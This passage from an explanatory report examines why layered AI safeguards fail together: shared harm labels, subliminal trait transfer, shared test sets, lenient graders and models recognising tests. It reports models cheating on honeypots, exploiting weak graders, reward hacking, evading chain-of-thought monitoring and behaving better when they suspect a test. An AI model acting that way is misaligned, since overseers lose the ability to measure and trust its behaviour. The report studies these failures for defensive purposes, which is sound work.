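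OpenAI's overview doesn't explain the decline. The trade news site Forkast reports that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which makes its internal reasoning harder to read. Forkast also reports that a measure of the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. If the design caused the decline, an engineering choice has weakened the same signal that accidental grading threatens, and hiding the chain of thought from graders would not restore it.

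OpenAI monitors the full record of Astra's internal use, including the chain of thought, and has added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use where the model operates tools. These monitors can still rely on the model's actions when its reasoning reveals little. The company also says it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

A safeguard that reads a model's activations could catch some of what a chain-of-thought monitor misses, as long as the training or design change that kept the information out of the text has left it detectable in the activations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers using tools that examine a model's internal workings found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had written nothing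 about this in its reasoning.

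## Shared training data and harm labels

A guard model from one company and a probe on another company's model may have learned what counts as harmful from the same examples, even if they share no base model or internal signals. Safety examples are expensive to collect and unpleasant to label, so developers reuse each other's. A few public datasets are now used to train guards, probes and refusal behavior. If one of these datasets consistently labels some kind of harmful content as harmless, every safeguard trained on it can learn the same mistake.

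### Where the examples come from

Preference datasets contain the comparisons between answers that RLHF and similar methods train on. Two well-known public ones, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, shape the refusals that models learn.

Other corpora attach a verdict, and usually a harm category, to each prompt or answer:

- BeaverTails contains 333,963 labeled question-and-answer pairs and another 361,903 comparisons between answers, according to *GSPR* (2025), a paper about a guard that trains on it. One corpus can therefore supply both a guard and the training of the model it protects.
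- Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, contains about 34,000 exchanges. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) traces some of its prompts to HH-RLHF and its answers to Mistral-7B, a small open model.
- WildGuardMix, from Ai2, mixes ordinary prompts with ones written to manipulate a model. GPT-4 labeled the training portion and people labeled the test portion, as *Trust The Typical* (2026) explains.

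More recently, developers have had language models write the examples from a list of rules. The company Astroware did this for the input guards described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its rules cover 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a model wrote harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic in similar vocabulary, so that the guards would have to learn the difference in intent. The finished corpus has about 1.26 million examples.

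These sources also draw on one another. *DT-Guard* (2026) pooled 1.9 million examples from public datasets to train a single guard. Two datasets with different names may therefore contain some of the same prompts.

### The same corpora in different layers

Different kinds of safeguards draw on this small group of corpora. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks answers as the model writes them, and *PolicyMem* (2026) moderates text by matching it to written policies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is about training the protected model itself. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses small add-on networks both to detect harm and to change how the model answers.

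| System | Kind of safeguard | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis (either version) | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADTGuard* | guard | | | yes | yes | yes |
| *GSPR* | guard | | yes | yes | yes | |
| *PolicyMem* | moderation system | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | probe | | | | | yes |
| *Disentangled Safety Adapters* | add-on networks | | | yes | yes | |
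| *Configurable Reward Model* | reward model | | | yes | yes | yes |
| *Curriculum Learning* | refusal training | yes | yes | | | |

Guards, a probe and a reward model have all been trained partly on one dataset, WildGuardMix, which Ai2 also used to build its own guard, WildGuard. The dataset contains GPT-4's judgments of what is harmful, so those judgments influence all of these safeguards, whatever base models they use.

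Separate safeguards can even share individual training examples. Going by the published counts, *ADTGuard* and *PolicyMem* started from the same 37,934 WildGuardMix training examples and from BeaverTails sets that differ by one example out of 27,186.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses one labeled dataset to train two consecutive layers, a router that detects what kind of harm an answer contains and a second model that rewrites the answer. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer and trained the second model to turn the unsafe answer into the safe one. If the labels in a pair are swapped, the model learns to turn a safe answer into a harmful one. The researchers relabeled the data to fit their own criteria, which could remove some of the original errors, but any new errors would still reach both layers.

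### How a labeling mistake travels

During fine-tuning, one wrong label among many correct ones on similar requests has little effect, because the correct examples push the model's weights the opposite way. If every example of a certain kind is labeled wrong, no correct examples offset the error, and the model learns to make the same mistake on new requests of that kind.

If the same harm labels are used to train both a model and its guard, both learn the labelers' mistakes. For example, if labelers mark requests for forged documents as harmless, the model trains on helpful answers to those requests and the guard is trained to allow them.

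A labeling mistake can also spread before training starts. Astroware's pipeline translated its English examples into 46 other languages and copied the English labels, so one wrong label could reappear in all of them. In one case, a model refused to translate a request into Swahili, and an English keyword check missed the refusal, which entered the corpus as a harmless example. Astroware then built a check that works across languages. It also had a second model verify that translated harmful requests were still harmful, but turned off this verification for several African languages, including Amharic, where the verifier had rejected 29 of 30 good translations in a trial.

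To see what a shared mistake costs, suppose forged documents account for 5% of harmful requests, both in the training set and in real use. The refusal behavior and the guard each miss 10% of other harmful requests. A layer trained on the wrong labels misses 90% of forged-document requests. Within each group of requests, the two layers fail independently. If both train on the wrong labels, then:

- each layer misses 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of harmful requests
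- both miss 0.95 × 0.10² + 0.05 × 0.90² = 5.0%

The other rows of the table use the same method. In the third row, each layer's data has wrong labels for a different category, and each category makes up 5% of harmful requests.

| Mislabeled category | Refusal misses | Guard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| One, in the guard's data only | 10% | 14% | 1.4% |
| A different one in each layer's data | 14% | 14% | 1.8% |
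| The same one in both | 14% | 14% | 5.0% |

In the last two rows, the layers are equally accurate and the data contain equally many mistakes, but the stack lets through almost three times as many harmful requests when the mistakes coincide. Adding a probe trained on the same labels would only reduce the share let through in that case from 5.0% to 3.7%. Adding a third layer that missed 10% of harmful requests, including 10% of those for forged documents, would reduce it to 0.5%.

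If the developer's test set has the same wrong labels, testing won't reveal the problem. Requests for forged documents are labeled harmless, so each layer seems to miss 10% of harmful requests and the pair seems to miss 1%. A better guard that blocked the forgery requests would appear to have more false refusals.

### How often labels are wrong

Several studies show how often a second opinion on a safety label differs from the first. None measures the error rate of safety labels in general, partly because people disagree about which labels are correct.

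Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from the training portion of WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Prompts that disguise their purpose changed from safe to harmful more often than plain ones did.

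The 27.5% overstates the rate for the whole corpus, because the researchers chose prompts that were hard for a set of classifiers to judge. The differences also aren't all mistakes. The students' agreement with each other was only κ = 0.55. If about half the prompts were harmful, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of all prompts, not much less often than they disagreed with the original labels. The students spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt.

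The students' labels still seem to have been somewhat better. When the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts, F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students'. The gain is small considering how many labels changed, but a large change in one kind of harm can have little effect on an average over all of them.

Most of the other second opinions come from language models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,460 examples from nine public datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, and had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic relabel each one. The models disagreed on 12,327 examples, or 38%, and people settled those. The 38% includes cases where the models agreed that an example was unsafe but chose different categories from a list of 15, so they disagreed less often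 about safety alone.

*DT-Guard* compared new labels from a model with the original ones and kept 58% of its initial 1.9 million examples after all its checks.

Some problems come from using data for a purpose it wasn't made for. In PKU-SafeRLHF, people marked the safer of two answers, which isn't necessarily a safe answer. *Curriculum Learning* reports that GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 of these pairs. Refusal training that treats those answers as good examples would teach the model to comply with harmful requests. HH-RLHF had a milder problem. In 87.2% of its pairs the rejected answer was also safe, so those pairs taught little about refusing. Removing both kinds left 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs. These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, some of which may be wrong.

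Labels can also change when someone copies a corpus or fills in missing values. *ADTGuard* used two versions of WildGuardMix whose training portions are the same size, but one has 597 fewer unsafe examples. If the two portions contain the same examples, at least 597 labels differ. The version with fewer unsafe examples also has 16 more safe examples in its test portion. *ADTGuard* removed 16 examples from the public version because they had no valid label, so someone probably counted missing labels as safe. *Disentangled Safety Adapters* counted Aegis 2.0 prompts as unsafe when annotators were evenly split. Rules like these can push every model trained on the data in the same direction.

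### The same data on different base models

Mo and colleagues also tested how much training data matters compared with a guard's starting point. They fine-tuned eight existing guards from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the same relabeled examples. The guards' accuracy ranged from 45% to 77% before this training and from 87% to 89% after it.

They then tested some of these guards on two corpora they had kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe content.

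| Guard | Before the new training | After it | After it, on unfamiliar corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 79.0 | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 80.2 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 69.9 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 75.6 | 90.9 | 65.6 |

The four guards performed about equally well on examples like those in the training data, but the Qwen guards did much worse than the other two on unfamiliar examples. A developer who runs guards from different families to get diverse errors may therefore get less diversity on familiar requests than on unfamiliar ones. That is only a guess, because Mo and colleagues reported how often each guard was wrong but not whether the guards were wrong on the same examples. The guards had also had different safety training before the experiment, so the remaining differences between them don't come only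 from their base models.

Adding data without changing the base model can also make a guard worse. When Astroware added translations without limiting their number, harmless translations dominated the corpus, and the guard caught fewer harmful requests in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* also reports that the guard flagged text as harmful just because it was in a non-Latin script. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware traced both failures to an imbalance between harmful and harmless examples across languages. A second guard trained on such a corpus could well have the same faults, even with a different base model.

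### From written rules to a probe

Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related requests show how a single set of labels passes through several layers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first steps, and Cunningham and colleagues the last one:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring certain chemicals.
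2. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software makes varied copies by translating and rewording the examples and by adding known ways of disguising a request.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes classifiers on the results. The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, both based on the same constitution.
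5. For the probe, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 scores each exchange. Its scores replace the original labels, and the probe learns to reproduce them from Claude Sonnet 4's activations.

If the constitution leaves out a dangerous activity, the omission affects every classifier and the probe. An error by the model that writes the examples in step 2 could also affect all of them. A mistake in step 5 affects only the probe, but in that step the same model family supplies both the labels and the activations.

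The fifth step may also remove some mistakes. The original labels mark each example as either harmful or harmless, while the classifier gives a score in between. If a single example has the wrong label, a classifier trained on many similar examples may still score it correctly, and the probe then learns from the better score. But if the same mistake runs through a whole category, the classifier learns it, and the probe learns it from the classifier.

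Cunningham and colleagues found that probes trained on the original labels performed about as well as probes trained on the classifier's scores, so the system probably doesn't need the extra step. A developer could remove one dependency by training the probe directly on the original labels, but these would still come from the same constitution.

Even with shared data, the probe and the external classifiers ranked attacks somewhat differently in the test described in the previous section. But those attacks sought weapons-related help that the rules were written to block. The test could show whether the layers fail differently on known kinds of harm, but probably not whether they all miss something that the rules omit.

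Giving each layer different examples generated from the same rules would not help much either. The probe used only about a quarter of the available exchanges, and more examples did not improve it, so Anthropic probably has enough data to split. Splitting it would protect against errors in individual examples, but the layers would still share any mistakes in the rules and any consistent tendencies of the model that writes the examples.

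### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the data catches only the mistakes that a reader can see. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
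2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model can pick up the teacher's preference for cats, and this effect appears most consistently when both come from the same model. Instructing the teacher to prefer cats slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and training shifts the student's weights to match those choices. If the two models start with the same weights, that shift can also bring the student closer to the teacher's preference. Other researchers have passed on more worrying traits this way, including misaligned behavior and attitudes toward political figures.

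Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is an artifact of one fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights W₀ frozen and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. In experiments on open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when all the weights were retrained.

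The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When a student had trained under Qwen's default prompt and the test used the same prompt, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With no prompt in the test, it never exceeded 13.1%. The researchers concluded that the effect is too fragile to pass on behavior reliably. They couldn't examine the original results on OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

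Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, separated two questions, whether the trait is in the data and whether the student learns it. Let s* be the teacher's hidden instruction, and let s be any other instruction that might explain the data. The expected error when predicting the data with instruction s is

L(s) = E[H(p(·|x, s*))] + E[KL(p(·|x, s*) ‖ p(·|x, s))]

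where p(·|x, s) is the model's probability distribution over answers to prompt x. The first term is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which doesn't depend on s. The second measures how far the predictions under s are from the teacher's, and it is zero only if they match. The hidden instruction therefore fits the data best, and in principle someone could recover it by searching for the instruction with the lowest error.

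They built a search method that approximated this. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, it produced an instruction that named the right animal. An earlier method did so in 7 runs, and the other methods in none. The search method also recovered traits from data that had no effect on the student under ordinary training. The researchers then changed how the student trained, either by adding meaningless tokens to its system prompt or by adjusting only the numbers that represent each token. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown none.

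Adjusting only that table doesn't use LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Still, Nief and colleagues found that the training method largely determines whether a student picks up the trait. So a student that shows no effect isn't evidence that the data are clean, since the same data could affect a student trained differently.

Testing a student only for the teacher's own trait can also miss the effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colors, animals and cities, then measured how much more likely the student became to name each of 30 options. In 75% of cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student favor green. The effect also occurred when the training data was math solutions or code, so it doesn't require meaningless data.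 They used LoRA throughout, so their results don't settle the dispute about it.

None of these studies tested whether a guard can pick up a blind spot this way. Suppose the model that writes a guard's training data is lenient about financial fraud. Its examples about weapons might carry a trace of that leniency, which a reviewer who read every example would not see. Several features of guard training make this more plausible:

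- The guard may come from the same base as the model that writes its data. This is likely when one company makes both.
- Developers normally use the same instruction template in training and in use, so the need for matching prompts offers little protection.
- Some developers use LoRA. Ferrao and colleagues used a version of it for their classifiers, although Astroware retrained all the weights of its guards.

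Having a model from another family write the data should reduce the risk but may not remove it. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics, as a guard's training data usually does. *UniGuard* (2026), whose guard trains partly on model-written data, lists the writing model's biases as a risk. A developer can test for such biases by training a guard on the model-written examples from some harm categories and checking whether its judgment changes in the others.

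### Reasons to share labels

Despite these risks, developers have good reasons to share labels between layers. If the refusal training and the guard follow different rules, users get refusals that neither set of rules intends. Sharing labels can also reduce the total number of mistaken refusals. If labeling mistakes make each of the two layers refuse 5% of harmless requests, the stack refuses about 5% when both layers make the same mistakes and 9.75% when their mistakes are independent.

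As with a shared base model, one repair can reach all the layers once the developer retrains them. If a new kind of harm appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain its classifiers and probe. Sharma and colleagues count this among the advantages of written rules, along with the ability to use the same labeled data for different kinds of safeguard. But somebody has to notice a labeling mistake before it can be repaired. Layers that learned from the same labels will tend to agree on the mislabeled requests, so there may be no disagreement to draw a reviewer's attention.

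A developer can keep most of the benefits by sharing the rules but not the labels. Two separate groups of people or models could label the examples using the same rules, one for refusal training and the other for the guard. Where their labels differ, a reviewer would look for a mistake or an unclear rule. Mo and colleagues used a similar procedure to settle disagreements between their three models.

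Comparing two groups' labels does not reveal the mistakes that both groups make. Mo and colleagues accepted, without a human check, the 20,133 examples on which all three models agreed. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, judges from different companies often made the same errors on safety data, so some of those unanimous labels are probably wrong. People could estimate how many by checking a random sample.

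## Shared test sets and graders

A developer can give each layer its own base model and training labels but still judge all the layers by the same test. Suppose the developer uses one set of red-team requests to train the layers, set their thresholds and decide whether the stack is ready for release. If the set contains no requests spread over several messages, the layers aren't trained on them, nobody adjusts a threshold for them, and the final test can't reveal misses on them. The layers may still handle such requests well, but the developer has no evidence that any of them does.

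### Setting thresholds on known attacks

One version of Anthropic's weapons safeguards used a small classifier to pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the "vast majority" of examples from internal red-team sets. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. This is a sensible rule for a first stage, which mainly has to avoid missing anything important, but it doesn't guarantee that the small classifier will flag attacks unlike those in the sets.

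In a made-up example, the classifier's scores for harmless chats form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for the red-team set center on 3 with the same spread, and its scores for a new style of attack center on 1.5. To flag 95% of the red-team set, the developer sets the threshold at about 1.36. The classifier then passes about 9% of harmless chats to the larger classifier and misses about 44% of the new attacks. Because the larger classifier never receives the missed attacks, the stack misses at least 44% of the new attacks however good the larger classifier is. A test on the red-team set would show the first stage missing only 5%.

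Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with the external classifiers using only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. But they chose the weights for combining two classifiers to minimize attack success on the test set itself. Equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair, so this probably made the result look only slightly better.

The choice of testers can matter more. In the bounty program that tested the two-classifier version, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a subject), though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The program's results alone made this version look more secure than it was.

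### Ten guard models on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as professional work, such as academic research or a security audit. The table covers the nine guards for which Young reports results on both sets of prompts.

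| Guard | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Fall in points | Harmful prompts caught, published (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion parameters (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
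| ShieldGemma, 9 billion (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion (Ai2) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

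The last two columns correct for the different shares of harmless prompts in the two collections. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the published prompts than on the new ones. The estimates come from each guard's overall rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and assume that it did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on the published ones.

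The larger Llama Guard's 26-point drop nearly disappears with this correction, because that guard caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in both collections. The three most accurate guards still lose roughly 40 to 60 points. Young suggests the two guards with the smallest drops may be better choices where new attacks are likely. But both flagged more than a third of harmless prompts, which few businesses would accept.

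A developer who stacked the three guards with the best published scores and assumed they fail independently would expect about 0.2% of harmful prompts to get through. With the guards' scores on the new prompts, the same calculation gives about 24%. Both calculations assume independence, so the whole difference arises because all three guards' published scores come from an easier set of prompts.

Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts, but says the data can't prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder, since they use styles of attack expected to succeed. Some are also questionable tests of a guard. One group includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and Young counts it as a miss when a guard lets through a prompt from that group. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far smaller than the largest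 drops in score. The study is therefore good evidence that published scores overstate how well these guards would do on unfamiliar prompts, but weak evidence of how large the overstatement is.

The guards also tended to fail together. Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong. If the guards had missed harmful prompts independently, each at its own measured rate, there would have been about 140. Some of the excess probably comes from prompts that were harder to classify, and some from prompts that were mislabeled.

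Studies also reuse published prompts. Young's collection includes harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the benchmark on which Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven layers. Their guard model blocked 98 of the benchmark's 100 harmful requests in the original wording. If that guard had trained on these requests or close copies, it would look stronger on them than on new requests, and their experiment couldn't have detected the difference.

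### Graders

A tester can compare a guard's verdict on a prompt with the prompt's label. To test trained refusal or a whole stack, the tester also needs a grader to decide whether the protected model's response is harmful.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the consistency of their model grader by comparing 6,474 pairs of calls in which it received exactly the same text, at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. In 4.7% of the pairs, the two verdicts on whether the response was harmful differed. The researchers therefore collected five verdicts on each response and took the majority. When they did this twice for the same responses, with separate verdicts each time, the majorities had a correlation of 0.926. Two runs of the attack on the bare model had a correlation of only 0.620, so random grading errors added little noise by comparison.

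Repeated grading can't correct a consistent error, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also used a model grader from a different developer. The two graders agreed on 78% to 87% of 120 responses from each run. Agreement corrected for chance (κ) was between 0.33 and 0.59, which they call fair to moderate.

The first grader was a safety-trained model, and it refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses. The second grader judged 167 of those 240 harmful. Counting the refusals as "not harmful" would have lowered the measured success of the first attack by 7 to 9 points for the bare model and for every safeguard except the guard model. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they checked for refusals that could distort a result.

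Finally, one of the researchers judged 618 responses without seeing the graders' verdicts or knowing which safeguard had been in place. The researcher marked 494 as harmful, and the automated graders marked 402. Both marked the same 342, so the graders missed 152 that the researcher considered harmful and flagged 60 that the researcher did not.

These figures overstate the usual error rate, because on 538 of the 618 responses the first grader had either split its five verdicts or refused to judge. But the researcher also disagreed with the grader on 17 of the 80 responses where all five verdicts matched. Replacing the graders' labels with the researcher's raised attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard, but didn't change the conclusion about pairs of safeguards. The researcher wasn't fully consistent either, repeating the earlier label on 93% of the responses labeled a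 second time.

A lenient grader makes every layer look better at once. Suppose it recognizes 80% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one.

- A layer that lets through 10% of harmful requests appears to let through 8%.
- Three such layers, if they fail independently, let through 0.1% together. A developer who multiplies their measured rates gets 0.8³ times that, or about 0.05%.
- A developer who keeps improving the stack until its measured rate falls to 1% stops at a true rate of 1.25%.

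The layers still rank in the same order, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The error is worse if the leniency is concentrated in one kind of harm. If a grader always mistakes fraud advice in business language for ordinary consulting, every layer gets a perfect score on such advice, however much of it gets through. A guard from the same model family as the grader might make the same mistake, in which case it would let the advice through and the grader would not count it as a failure. Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models that make similar mistakes, so this is a reasonable worry.

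Anthropic's red-team program used model graders too. Models wrote a list of criteria for each target question and measured how detailed an answer was by the number of criteria it met. The paper applies this method to all four systems it compares, so a weakness in the method could make all four look safer than they are.

### Models that recognize a test

Better test questions and graders have limited use if the protected model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

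Test awareness can distort many kinds of evidence at once. Three different teams may build a refusal test, a simulated office and a search for sabotage, but all three depend on the model acting as it would in real use. The distortion can also reach monitors, because developers may tune a monitor on misbehavior from tests, and that data lacks any misbehavior the model withheld during them. Tests of a guard model on a fixed set of texts are less exposed, because its verdicts on those texts don't depend on whether the protected model notices a test.

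OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI wrote in it that each generation of models gets better at detecting tests. More capable models more easily notice inconsistent replies from software tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behavior, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

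The most detailed measurement comes from the company's own researchers. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real use. Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and gives these figures:

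- The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.
- All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.
- In attempts where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8% of the time.

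The models looked less safe under test than they were in use, which is the opposite of the usual fear. The second guess probably led them to treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

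In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

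The added sentence may have worked when OpenAI's plain statement did not because it mentioned both the test and what was being measured. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. From this and other signs, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, although Fable 5.2's honeypot scores looked far better. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

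To see what such behavior does to a test result, suppose a model takes shortcuts 34% of the time when it suspects nothing and 7% when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 70% of tests. The developer then measures

0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 34% ≈ 15%

Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would measure the 15% more precisely, but the estimate would still be less than half the true rate.

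Other developers' models also notice tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, when Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios classic honeypots. The post also describes a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR named test awareness as its main concern and rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

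OpenAI's latest models may be harder still to test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Chain-of-thought monitoring is one way to detect that a model has recognized a test, so better evasion makes test awareness harder to measure.

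The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has warned British policymakers that monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The warning is about monitoring in general, so it is only indirectly relevant to how much anyone can trust tests.

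### Private questions and independent tests

The simplest remedy for benchmark overlap is to test on prompts that no layer's developers have seen. This is worthwhile because performance was much worse on unfamiliar data in Young's results, as it was for Mo and colleagues' retrained guards and Yang's hand-written rules.

Private test sets become less useful with reuse, however. Each time a developer looks at the results and adjusts a layer, the set influences the design a little more, until it is effectively part of the tuning data. Private sets also need to be large. Even a perfect score on Young's 135 new harmful prompts would establish, with 99% confidence, only that a guard misses no more than about 3% of similar ones.

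A developer with enough prompts could tune each layer on a different set, preferably written by a different group, and test the combined layers on yet another set before approving them. A kind of attack missing from one set might then appear in another. This works less well if every group thinks of the same attacks, and the groups usually have to agree on which harms to look for.

Outside testers can supply questions and graders that a developer would not have thought of. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests reinforced what it had found about its own reasoning models, and Anthropic said OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI also gave four outside assessors access to internal resources, including training and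 evaluation data, in November 2026. Such access would let them look for overlap directly, though developers' control over test access and environments creates its own dependencies.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, runs the same tests on models from many developers and pays for its public assessments itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports Gray Swan's reward hacking results, which ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, while peralice's honeypot benchmark gave that model about 30%. Two independent sets of tests can thus differ by a factor of about seven on roughly the same question, and a developer relying on only one of them would not discover the difference.

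Using an independent test doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on Gray Swan's tests, but it showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor. Its score of 0.8% could mean that it rarely cheats, that it recognizes the tests, or some of both.

Comparing test results with real use gets closer to an answer, and OpenAI has started tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Real use is also limited evidence, because rare dangers may never come up in the sample and someone still has to judge what the model did. Replaying real conversations in a simulation allows more control, but OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies.

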